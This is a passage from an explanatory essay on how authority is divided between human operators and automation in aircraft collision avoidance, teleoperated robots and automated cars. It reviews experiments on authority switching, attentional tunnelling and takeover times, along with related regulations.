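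According to MiGFlug, the BFU asked for the ambiguity to be resolved in favour of TCAS, and Japan made the same request after two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in 2001. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its regulations in November 2003 to give advisories priority over controllers' instructions. In its guidance, the International Air Transport Association (IATA) now tells pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with air traffic control. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from Switzerland's civil aviation office (FOCA), describes this as an obligation to respond immediately.

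A priority rule suits this conflict because TCAS coordinates the advisories it gives the two crews. Each crew can expect the other aircraft to move the opposite way, but only if both follow TCAS. If one pilot follows a conflicting instruction from the controller instead, the two aircraft may end up on a collision course even though the other crew responded correctly.

But the rule only partly supports Inagaki's view. It places the machine's choice above the controller's, but in most cockpits the pilots still have to carry it out, and they often do so badly. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski assessed pilots' responses using radar data from nine million flight hours. They classified only 38% of advisories as followed, and in 58% of cases pilots flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the advisory. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but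 pilots were still responding incorrectly to almost a third. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

These figures don't establish how much danger resulted. FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots told to climb or descend did not reach the required vertical rate, which is less serious than going the wrong way. It also reports that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation behind the study, admitted it could not directly determine whether incorrect responses had made flights less safe. The *TCAS RA Survey* of pilots found that only about 15% of those who had received an advisory had been involved in an event where the crew did not follow one. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the survey counts pilots and the radar study counts advisories. Some crews may also have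 believed they were complying when the radar showed otherwise.

One response is to let the machine carry out the advisory as well as issue it. Airbus promotes a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly the manoeuvre correctly. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 jets to follow the advisory without pilot action, partly because it feared that crews would react too slowly or incorrectly.

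### When the machine is wrong

A machine that acts on its own can be wrong about the danger, as in the 737 MAX crashes. Inagaki accepts that computers fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data, and that operators may have to watch an unreliable machine on top of their own work. Inagaki and Sheridan add that engineers tend to tolerate more false alarms to miss fewer dangers.

The machine can also misjudge whether the operator is impaired. In the illustrative calculation, if a missed action does twice as much harm as a needless one, the machine should act after an impaired operator's silence but not after an alert operator's. If it mistakes one for the other, it will make the wrong decision even if it has assessed the alarm's reliability correctly.

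Aerospace professor Amy Pritchett considers a model in which autonomy acts independently and "grab[s] the controls" while people passively oversee it to be flawed, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*. She wants designers to build teams of people and machines that depend on each other and share responsibility. Good teamwork might prevent many emergencies, but designers still have to decide what the machine should do when the person stops responding.

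Inagaki responds by limiting when the machine acts and letting people reverse what it does. The machine should intervene only on strong evidence, and it can get better evidence by waiting until late in the available time. Inagaki and Sheridan also propose that when a machine has the right to take over, people should have the right to take authority back. Soft protection gives drivers this right during lane changes, and they suggest that an override could also help when a car brakes automatically by mistake.

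Their proposal draws partly on driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki ran with two colleagues. Warnings did not prevent enough accidents when drivers ignored them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept hard protection, which stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that prevents them from doing what they want. However, the simulated computer made no mistakes, so the drivers never experienced braking for a danger that did not exist.

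An override is valuable when the operator is alert and the machine is wrong, and it does little harm when she is unconscious, because she will not use it. The difficult case is an operator who is awake but fixated or confused, like the first officer at Nagoya, who kept pushing against the autopilot. Such a person may use the override to cancel the action that would have saved the aircraft. The designer also has to decide whether the machine may take control again after being overruled, because the human and the machine may then end up competing for it.

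Inagaki's position comes close to that of Billings if the human can easily override the machine. They still differ on decisions that leave no time for an override. Near V1, a pilot who takes authority back from the computer may no longer have enough runway to stop.

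## The view that authority should be settled resource by resource

Billings gives the human final authority, while Inagaki would give it to the machine in some emergencies. Researchers at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, and ISAE, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, propose that the human and the machine have separate rights over each resource, such as the steering. Under their proposal, neither has general priority, and the rights can change during a mission when the plan stops working.

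Tessier and Dehais start from the fact that both the operator and the machine can fail. They object that designers often neglect the operator's failures, but they don't trust the machine to manage alone either, since its algorithms can only do what their designers built them to do. This is also why they prefer to speak of authority rather than autonomy. In robotics, autonomy describes only the machine, but either agent can gain or lose authority over a resource.

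The group looks for conflicts rather than human errors. An error is a departure from the expected procedure, but Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, point out that procedures are not always well defined and that operators sometimes replace them with safer ones. Experts also make errors and correct most of them. A conflict exists whenever an agent cannot reach a goal that matters, whoever is right. A machine could therefore detect a conflict without first judging whether its operator had made an error, but it would still need a way to decide who should prevail.

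### The plan as a graph of resources

*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes an authority controller, a program on board the robot that detects conflicts and tries to resolve them. The robot's planning software lists what each task needs before it can start and what it changes. The controller matches the needs of later tasks with the results of earlier ones to turn the plan into a graph that shows which resources depend on which others. It can then trace the effects of losing a resource.

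*Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, by Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, gives the fullest account. Each link in their graph identifies the agent that created it, so the controller can determine whether the robot or the operator is using the steering. The links also record whether a task needs a resource throughout, as the robot needs its position until it arrives, or only to start, in which case losing the resource later does no harm.

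The controller looks for two kinds of conflict:

- In a destruction conflict, a resource disappears while something is using it. The cause may be broken hardware, a software error, a failed task or the breach of a constraint.
- In a pre-emption conflict, a resource that only one user can have at a time has two, because one agent has claimed it while the other was using it.

When it finds a conflict, the controller identifies everything that depends on the affected resource and checks each agent's rights over it. It then asks the planner for a solution in a fixed order:

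1. The planner looks for a new plan that keeps all the current goals and leaves authority unchanged. It cannot take a resource that the operator is using unless the robot already has the right to pre-empt it. Sending the operator information is one of the actions it can include.
2. If there is no such plan, the planner may change the agents' authority over the disputed resource, or over another resource that would make a plan possible.
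3. If that fails too, the planner gives up one or more goals.

This order protects the operator's rights as long as a change of plan is enough to resolve the conflict. But she can lose authority before the mission loses a goal. A designer might reasonably prefer that the robot abandon a waypoint rather than take the steering from the person driving it.

### The operator takes the steering and the robot takes it back

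Mercier and colleagues work through two examples. In the first, the robot is driving itself to a waypoint when the operator unexpectedly moves the joystick. She has the right to pre-empt the steering and the robot only has access to it, so her command takes priority. But the steering now has two users in the graph, which is a pre-emption conflict. The controller adds the operator's unknown destination to the graph as a goal and requests a plan that serves both goals. One solution, which doesn't require changing anyone's authority, is to let her steer and resume the drive to the waypoint as soon as she releases the joystick.

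This suits an operator who wants to make a short detour. But the robot has no information about her destination, so it cannot calculate whether she will leave it enough energy to reach its own destination.

In the second example, the operator is still steering when the robot comes too close to an obstacle. This is a destruction conflict, because the safe distance, one of the resources in the plan, no longer exists. The solution is to transfer the right to pre-empt the steering from the operator to the robot, which then begins an emergency manoeuvre. Unlike ordinary driving, this manoeuvre does not require a safe distance, because its purpose is to restore one. Once the distance is safe again, the robot releases the steering and the operator can go on driving.

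The two versions differ on what rights she has afterwards. In the English version, the robot gains authority over her "temporarily". In the French version, the new relation stays in force, so she gets the steering back with access only, and the robot keeps pre-emption. Under the French version, if the robot later drives towards a hole that its sensors have missed, she cannot take the steering until the robot releases it.

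A designer could add a rule that returns the right to the driver, but would have to decide when it applies. The rule might apply as soon as the distance is safe, after a period of careful driving, or when she asks. Mercier and colleagues call the criteria for gaining and losing authority "meta-authority" and leave them to future experiments. But a rival to Billings's principle needs these criteria above all, because they determine when the machine may overrule the person.

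### The battery experiment

The group's evidence comes mainly from the experiment in which a robot with a failing battery started for home while its operator was examining a target. Dehais and colleagues recruited 13 people from the French defence staff at ISAE, all of whom had operated robots before. Each participant sat in a closed room and could not see the robot, which was outdoors. The screen showed panoramic video from the robot, a map, the stage of the mission, the control mode and the robot's condition. In supervised mode the robot drove itself, but any movement of the joystick gave the participant control until they let go.

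The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to the search area, scanned it, and asked the participant to take over when it was close to the target, a metre-long piece of black metal with a short message on each side. The participant had to bring the robot's camera within 1.5 metres of the target to read and compare the messages. The simulated battery failure came while the participant was doing this.

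In training, the participants practised dealing with four possible failures, including a low battery, for which the instruction was to let the robot return to base immediately. The experimenters then checked that they had understood. Even so, nine of the 13 kept trying to read the target. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot began to roll away, and they took control again. They had 50 seconds to notice the failure. Afterwards they said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them, and that they had noticed neither the low battery nor the other changes on the screen.

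Psychologists call this perseveration, meaning continuing an activity after it is no longer relevant. Dehais and colleagues suggest that the participants were strongly committed to identifying the target because it was the point of the mission, and that such a commitment is hard to drop.

An eye-tracker and chest electrodes recorded where the participants looked and how fast their hearts beat. The averages during the battery failure were as follows.

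| Measure during the battery failure | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot return |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats per minute | 3.2 beats per minute |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Areas looked at, out of nine | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Participants who looked at the battery icon | None | All four |

Dehais and colleagues take the figures as signs that the conflict caused stress and narrowed the participants' attention. Among the nine who persisted, there were statistically significant further increases in heart rate and narrowing of gaze after the battery failed. However, both trends had begun earlier in the mission. Because every participant experienced the battery failure, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of spending longer on a demanding task. The four who let the robot return had also stopped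 driving, which might by itself have slowed their hearts and freed them to look around.

The differences before the failure are harder to explain in this way. During the first three stages, the four already looked less at the video and across more of the screen, and their heart rates were lower during the search and identification. Dehais and colleagues did not test these differences statistically because the group had only four people, but if larger studies confirmed them, a machine might be able to detect an operator at risk before anything went wrong.

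In the 2010 papers, 10 of 14 participants persisted, compared with 9 of 13 in the 2012 publications. One of the ten had looked at the battery icon, but none of the nine had, so the later analysis may have left out that participant. None of the papers mentions an exclusion. Dehais and colleagues warn that the sample was small and that they tested only one kind of conflict.

### Measuring attentional tunnelling

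If an operator can miss three signs on her screen, the machine needs another way to detect that she has missed them. Tessier and Dehais describe a first attempt to measure attentional tunnelling. A focus score combines the share of time the operator spends looking at the video, the number of screen areas she looks at and how often she switches between them. A cardiac stress score combines her heart rate with how much it varies. The system uses rules written by experts to merge the two into a tunnelling score, which it then converts into a low, medium or high alert.

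They show the results for two participants. One never understood the conflict, and the alert rose to high during manual steering and stayed there. For the other, who did understand it, the alert also rose to high during manual steering and was still high when the conflict began. It fell to medium about five seconds after the conflict ended and to low about five seconds later.

Tessier and Dehais say that both results agree with what they observed. But the alert was high for both participants when the battery failed, so the robot could not have used it to predict which of them would understand. A needless alert does little harm if the robot uses the score only to decide whether to send a message, but a robot that used it to decide whether to take away the steering would have taken it from both participants.

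Where a person looks is also weak evidence of what she knows. In the 2010 results, seven of the ten participants who persisted had looked at one or more of the three signs, so a robot that treated a glance as proof of understanding would have been wrong about them.

### Replacing the video with an explanation

Adding another alarm may not help an operator who is already ignoring several. The group's remedy, which it calls a cognitive countermeasure, is to replace what she is looking at with an explanation. Dehais had already tried the method with pilots who persisted in a mistaken course.

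Mercier and colleagues tested it on the robot in a second run of the battery experiment with 12 people. During the conflict, a message replaced the panoramic video for four seconds, saying that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. All 12 participants then looked at the battery icon, the control mode and the return notice, and ten gave control back at once. Of the other two, one took 26 seconds to release the robot completely and the other took 50. Both said they had understood the conflict but wanted to stay near the targets because they thought the battery would last long enough. Tessier and Dehais's review reports the result as 9 out of 11, with the same two exceptions.

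In the first run, only four of 14 participants had understood the conflict. If the message had made no difference, a gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. But the groups may have differed in other ways, because the researchers ran the two experiments separately and do not report assigning people to them at random. They also timed the second group from when the message appeared rather than from the battery failure, so an immediate response in that run was not necessarily an immediate response to the failure. A better test would randomly assign people to the countermeasure, the same message in the usual part of the screen, or four seconds without video. This would show whether the explanation or the interruption made the difference.

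The two participants who kept driving are a harder case because, unlike most operators in the first run, they knew about the battery and thought that staying near the targets was worth the risk. Further explanation may not help when an operator has the facts and still disagrees, and someone has to make the final decision.

The experiment did not apply the controller's answer. In the graph for this run, the robot had the right to pre-empt the steering and the operator had only access, but both could still drive. The run therefore tested whether a machine can get its operator to give up control, not whether it can safely take control from her. Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that they had also not yet tested whether the robot can revise its own plan after an unexpected takeover, or whether it can take authority when the operator does nothing or is no longer there.

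### Conflict for control in mixed-initiative robots

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin encountered the same contest while developing robots for disaster sites. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), they treat the robot as a resource over which two agents have rights, as the Toulouse group does, and hold that the more capable agent should be in control at any given moment. The operator drives their robot by remote control in one mode, and it navigates by itself in the other. Both the operator and a switching program can change the mode.

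In a simulated disaster site, the robot navigated better with this arrangement than when only the operator could switch. Operators also reported a lower workload and did better on a second task they performed at the same time. But in an experiment with a physical robot, the operator and the program kept overriding each other, which Chiou and colleagues call conflict for control.

The conflict comes from how the program measures who is more capable. It compares the robot's actual motion with the motion that a route planner would choose to reach the current goal. If the difference is large, the program switches control, on the assumption that whoever is driving is doing badly. But an operator who turns aside to inspect something produces the same difference as one who is lost. The program takes control from her, she takes it back, and the program takes it again because she is still off the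 planned route.

Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, tried to prevent this by giving the program information about the operator. A webcam follows the position of her head to estimate whether she is attending to the screen. Another program uses the robot's heading and its distance from places of interest to estimate where she wants to go. The switching program then applies a ranked list of rules, in which the first rule that fits takes priority. In outline:

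1. If the operator is not attending and the robot is driving itself, it continues.
2. If she is not attending but has manual control, the robot takes over if it is moving or if she does not appear to be exploring.
3. If she has manual control and appears to be exploring a place of interest, she keeps it.
4. In other cases, control changes only if the robot's motion is far from what the planner would choose, and not while the robot is reversing.

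Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site, once with the original program and once with the new one. The order varied between participants so that practice would not favour either program. They had to find and inspect several objects, and at times they also had to compare rotated shapes, which added to their workload.

| Average per run | Original program | Program with information about the operator |
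|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by the participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Changes of mode made by the program | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| All changes of mode | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Time to finish | 283 seconds | 272 seconds |

All of these differences except the one in time were statistically significant. The paper prints a p-value of 0.23 for collisions, which would not be significant, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to 0.023, so 0.23 is probably a misprint. Participants' overall workload did not change significantly.

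This is better evidence than the countermeasure experiment, because the same people used both systems. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the principle that the more capable agent should take control. Much of the improvement seems to have come from a program that intervened about half as often and left the operator alone when it could identify what she was doing. The trial had no condition in which the program could only give advice, so it cannot show whether people need a program that takes control at all. Even with the new program, conflicts still occurred about once a minute.

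The program estimates the operator's destination, which the Toulouse controller has to treat as unknown. But it needs prior knowledge of the area to recognise exploration. If an operator sees something that isn't marked on the map and drives towards it, the program may again rate her driving as poor.

### A switching rule based on expected cost

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose a mathematical rule for when control should switch between the human and the machine. Only one is in control at each step, and both act to minimize the same total penalty, which includes poor performance, such as being far from the target, and the burden of switching.

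Suppose that the machine is in control. The rule depends on four quantities:

- D is the amount by which future costs would fall if the human took control.
- h is the cost of the human's part in a switch, such as the effort of turning her attention to the task.
- a is the cost of the machine's part in a switch.
- p is the probability that the human's override goes ahead when the machine has not offered her control.

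There are then three options worth considering. The table compares their expected costs with the cost of leaving the machine in control.

| Option | Expected change in cost |
|---|---|
| The machine stays in control | 0 |
| The human overrides without an offer | h − pD |
| The machine offers control and the human accepts | h + a − D |

An override avoids the cost a, but it may not go ahead, and in the model the human's cost h arises either way. A handover costs more but is certain to succeed. It follows from the table that:

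- an override is better than leaving the machine in control if D is greater than h/p;
- an override is better than a handover if D is less than a/(1 − p);
- a handover is better than leaving the machine in control if D is greater than h + a.

The first two conditions can both hold only if p is greater than h/(h + a). Below that threshold, an override is never the option with the lowest loss.

In Banik and Hovakimyan's example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the machine should stay in control while D is below about 0.43. Between 0.43 and 0.67 the operator should override, and above 0.67 the machine should offer a handover. If p is 0.3, the machine should stay in control until D reaches 0.5 and then offer a handover. A machine whose operator is unlikely to step in should therefore offer a handover instead of waiting for the operator to take control.

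The thresholds printed in the paper do not always select the option with the lowest cost in its cost table. When p is 0.3 and D is 0.4, they select a handover, although this costs 0.1 more than leaving the machine in control. When D rises to 1.2, they select an override, which lowers the cost by 0.06, although a handover would lower it by 0.7. Both mistakes occur when the operator is unlikely to intervene, so they are the least likely to be corrected.

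When the human is in control, the machine can take over only with her agreement, and the switch is worthwhile only if it saves more than h + a. The human therefore always has higher authority. The rule can serve as a recommendation about who should be driving at a given moment, but unlike the Toulouse controller, it never gives the machine the right to take control from her. It would not help if the operator lost consciousness, because she could not agree to the switch.

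Estimating p is also difficult. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest counting how often the operator overrides the machine when she has the chance. But a low count, like silence after an alarm, could mean either that she is inattentive or that she is attentive and the machine seldom needs correcting.

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated drone that had three seconds to descend to a target altitude. The "human" was a second control program that corrected errors faster, and the researchers chose the values of p themselves. The average cost was 40.5 with the rule, 6% lower than with the simulated human always in control (43.2) and 11% lower than with the machine always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its own results. Control changed hands an average of 1.8 times per run, but a real person could hardly take over a drone and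 hand it back within three seconds.

### Who sets the costs

All of these methods depend on judgements made in advance. In the Toulouse controller, someone must decide which goals the planner may give up and how close to an obstacle is too close. Panagopoulos and colleagues ask experts to rank the rules by how much harm a failure would do, and acknowledge that such rankings are highly subjective. Banik and Hovakimyan let designers adjust h and a to get the level of human involvement they want. If a designer raised h from 0.3 to 0.8 and left a at 0.2, the threshold for p would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. The rule would then stop recommending overrides to an operator whose p is 0.7, although neither she nor the machine had changed.

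Experiments might show how much effort a takeover requires, but values are harder to settle this way. Suppose the planners of the battery mission value the robot ten times as much as the information on the target. If staying would certainly obtain the information, it is worth doing only while the chance of losing the robot is below 10%. An operator who values the robot only twice as much as the information would accept a risk of up to 50%. The planners and the operator could therefore disagree about whether to stay even if they agreed on every fact about the battery.

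Banik and Hovakimyan's model excludes this kind of disagreement by assuming that both agents have the same costs. In practice, the machine would have the costs its designers gave it. When it prevails over the operator, so do its designers' priorities, even though she may be the only one who can see the target. Billings wanted an override partly to protect against designers' mistakes, and a mistake in the costs is harder to notice than a faulty switch.

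The same objection applies to a fixed rule, since designers also choose the hard limits on an aircraft. But pilots can learn a fixed limit before they fly, while an operator may discover a cost only when the machine acts on it.

### Whether operators can follow changing rights

An operator who shares authority resource by resource has to know which resources she may take and which the machine may take from her. The robot's drive to a waypoint involves four resources, and the agents' rights over each can be in any of six states, which makes 1,296 combinations. Most would never occur, and she would only need to notice the changes, but in the battery experiment most of the trained participants missed a single change even though three signs indicated it.

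The Toulouse researchers recognise this difficulty. Dehais and colleagues consider it meaningless for automation to override an operator who does not understand what it is doing, and Mercier and colleagues list the operator's awareness of the situation and acceptance of the system among the problems still to solve. The countermeasure is their most developed answer, but it would not suit every vehicle. A slow robot can probably do without its operator's view for four seconds, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 110 metres in that time.

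They also suggest looking for ways to influence operators without disturbing them, including "subliminal" guidance. This might prevent some conflicts over steering, but an operator would find it harder to know whether a decision was her own. If the guidance were wrong, she would have less reason to question it than to question an open instruction.

The Nagoya accident shows what can happen when authority is divided between resources and the crew do not know it. The first officer could move the elevator against the autopilot, while the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser. The Toulouse controller might not have detected a pre-emption conflict, because each surface had only one user. It could have detected one if its designers had also listed the aircraft's pitch, which both agents were trying to control, as a resource. Mercier and colleagues require designers to define resources at a level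 of detail that lets the controller find conflicts, but designers can do this only if they foresee which controls may work against each other. Airbus had foreseen this conflict and warned of it in the manual, but the warning did not prevent the accident.

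## Can a supervisor take over in time after a failure?

Billings relied on pilots to step in when the automation failed, and Inagaki wanted people to be able to take authority back from a machine that was wrong. Both approaches work only if supervisors can take over quickly and then do the right thing. Most measurements of how well people do this come from research on cars that drive themselves in some conditions and return control to the driver when those conditions end.

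### The steps of a takeover

To take over, a supervisor has to notice that something has changed, understand what it is, regain the controls and then act well. Someone who is already driving has less to do. Most drivers respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead within 1.5 seconds, according to a report by the engineering consultancy Exponent that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) published. A supervisor may first have to look up from a film, put down a phone and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

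Researchers usually measure takeover time from the machine's request to the start of manual driving, but they disagree about when manual driving starts. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and measured to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressure on the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Other studies measure to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. The time this takes changes little from one scenario to another, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is largely a reflex, so most of the variation in takeover time seems to come from understanding the situation and deciding what to do. Both measurements end before anyone can tell whether the driver acted well.

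### How long requested takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, was the main reference for several years. All the studies involved automation of at least level 2, at which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual request alone. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down, while age had no consistent effect.

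Traffic also affects takeover time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. In another experiment, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average, and old drivers took 4.3 seconds.

Drivers have taken over faster in real cars, averaging 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Liang and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful about applying simulator results to the road. But the drivers may have differed as much as the setting. The manufacturers' drivers were presumably trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so owners who are watching a film may well be slower.

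The main question of the 2025 review was how much warning drivers need, which researchers call the time budget. These are six of the experiments it compares:

| Speed | Warning given (seconds) | Mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 / 7 | 2.10 / 2.89 |
| 110 km/h | 4 / 8 | 2.28 / 2.80 |
| 97 km/h | 4 / 7 | 1.75 / 1.79 |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 / 7.5 | 2.07 / 1.91 |
| 64 km/h | 5 / 8 / 10 | 2.05 / 2.45 / 2.60 |
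| 60 km/h | 3 / 7 / 11 / 15 | 2.07 / 2.98 / 3.47 / 3.08 |

In most of these studies, drivers who had more warning took longer to take over. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how much time people think they have, and a short takeover may be a sign of haste. Studies that recommend a time budget suggest 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that these recommendations leave drivers an average of 6 seconds after a takeover that takes 2.65 seconds.

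Some drivers are also much slower than the average. The older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% of them would need more than 7 seconds, a warning time that many experiments use. Some would have hurried if their situation had been urgent, but hurried takeovers tend to be worse.

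Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time, using cabin sensors and the traffic outside, and add a buffer. They advise against making every warning longer, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. A long warning also requires the car to detect its limit from far away. At 120 km/h, a car travels 233 metres in 7 seconds and 500 metres in 15 seconds. It can give that much notice before a motorway exit, but not when a sensor has just failed.

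### When a quick takeover goes wrong

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that their 2019 meta-analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well. They add that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so a study's mean time can look safe even if a few drivers crashed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which takeover quality also depended on mental load and on how well drivers understood the situation.

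The quality of a takeover is harder to measure. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use and no accepted standard. Some researchers count a takeover as good if the car never comes within a few seconds of a collision. Others object that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. One group fixed an acceptable collision rate in advance and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds between taking over and reaching the hazard. Another found that drivers with 7 seconds' warning still had poor situation awareness, although they had taken over in less than 3 seconds.

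Air France flight 447 crashed after a quick and disastrous takeover from the autopilot. The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice in its airspeed probes made the readings unreliable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the data as designed, disengaged the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer protections.

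Unlike the crew in the Everglades, these pilots noticed the disconnection. The pilot flying made large, rapid roll inputs and raised the nose to 11 degrees within 10 seconds. The investigators thought startle and emotional shock could explain why these inputs were excessive. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Less than a minute after the disconnection, before the captain had returned from his rest, the aircraft left its flight envelope. It stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

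This takeover was fast by the usual measure, because the pilot noticed the change and had the controls almost at once. But he did not understand the situation, and his inputs made it worse. More time might not have saved him, since he already had more than most studies recommend for drivers. However, he had no warning before the autopilot disconnected, so he had to work out what had failed while flying. The autopilot also disconnected in conditions that the crew had never practised. When an autopilot does all the routine flying at high altitude, pilots get little practice there, and they may then have to take over when the instruments are least reliable.

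### Failures without a warning

A machine can request a takeover only if it detects that it needs one. If it fails without requesting one, the supervisor has to notice the failure from the machine's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that mean takeover times were longer without a request than with one given by sound or vibration.

That comparison probably understates the problem. Without a takeover request, researchers have to choose whether to start timing at the fault, at its first visible effect or when a crash becomes likely. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so the average omits the worst failures unless researchers count them separately. Most operators in the Toulouse battery experiment would have had no takeover time, even though their screens showed signs of the change, which a silent failure would not provide.

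Reviews of takeover models suggest that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in ordinary driving. The most promising models describe a driver who accumulates evidence of danger and acts when the evidence passes a threshold. A car that drifts slowly out of its lane provides little evidence at first, so the driver reacts late. She can react sooner by lowering her threshold, but then she will also take over when nothing is wrong.

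Suppose a supervisor doubts the machine 1,000 times, and it has really failed in five of these cases. If she takes over every time, she catches all five failures and makes 995 needless takeovers. If she waits two seconds and can then dismiss 95% of the false alarms, she makes only about 50 needless takeovers, but she has two seconds less to deal with each real failure. At 120 km/h, a car travels 67 metres in that time.

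A needless takeover may do no harm on an empty road, but in traffic a startled driver may brake hard in front of another car or steer out of a manoeuvre that the machine was performing correctly. Experience also tends to make her less vigilant, because 199 of every 200 doubts turn out to be unfounded.

### What the law requires of a requested takeover

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for automated lane keeping systems. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that such a system drives the vehicle instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that the current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes.

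When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. It must also suspend any built-in display that the driver is using for something other than driving, which helps with the first step, noticing the demand. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down and stops. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure. It should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

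At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at the permitted rate takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The machine must therefore be able to drive itself for about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after detecting that the driver needs to take over. Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time, but some studies recommend 15, and a driver whose car has suffered a severe failure may not get even 10.

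A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general, including those in driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A drafting proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a weaker requirement because a car can reduce a risk without minimising it.

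In the UK, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* determines who is responsible while control changes hands. It defines a "user-in-charge" as a person who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it because the automation is engaged. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, this person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. A company is responsible for the driving instead, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* by the law firm SHMA.

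After a transition demand, the person keeps this immunity until the end of the transition period, the time allowed for taking control. If they take over sooner and the vehicle has already created a dangerous situation, they remain immune for its consequences unless their driving after taking over falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The Act removes much of the double bind that Woods described, because the user-in-charge is not responsible for driving that the machine controls. But this immunity ends when the period ends, whether or not the person has understood what is happening, so its fairness depends on how much time the slowest drivers get. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the section that defines the user-in-charge did not take effect then, and the published version still contains provisions that are not in force.

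### The case for never asking

Developers of driverless cars go further and conclude that no person should have to take over at short notice. The car must then be able to reach a low-risk state on its own. Cruise ran its San Francisco robotaxis this way, with nobody in the driver's seat and no remote supervisor watching continuously.

The rules themselves provide a good argument against relying on a driver to take over. A car that requests a takeover needs a fallback anyway, because its driver may be asleep or unconscious. If the fallback is safe, the car doesn't need the driver to prevent a crash. If it is unsafe, the request protects only drivers who respond in time and act well. A startled driver may also do something worse than the machine would have done.

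Longer warnings don't answer this argument, because they help only with limits that the machine can foresee. A better alarm doesn't answer it either, because it may wake a driver but can't restore skills she has lost through lack of practice. Removing the need for a person to take over also means that she can't be blamed for doing it too slowly.

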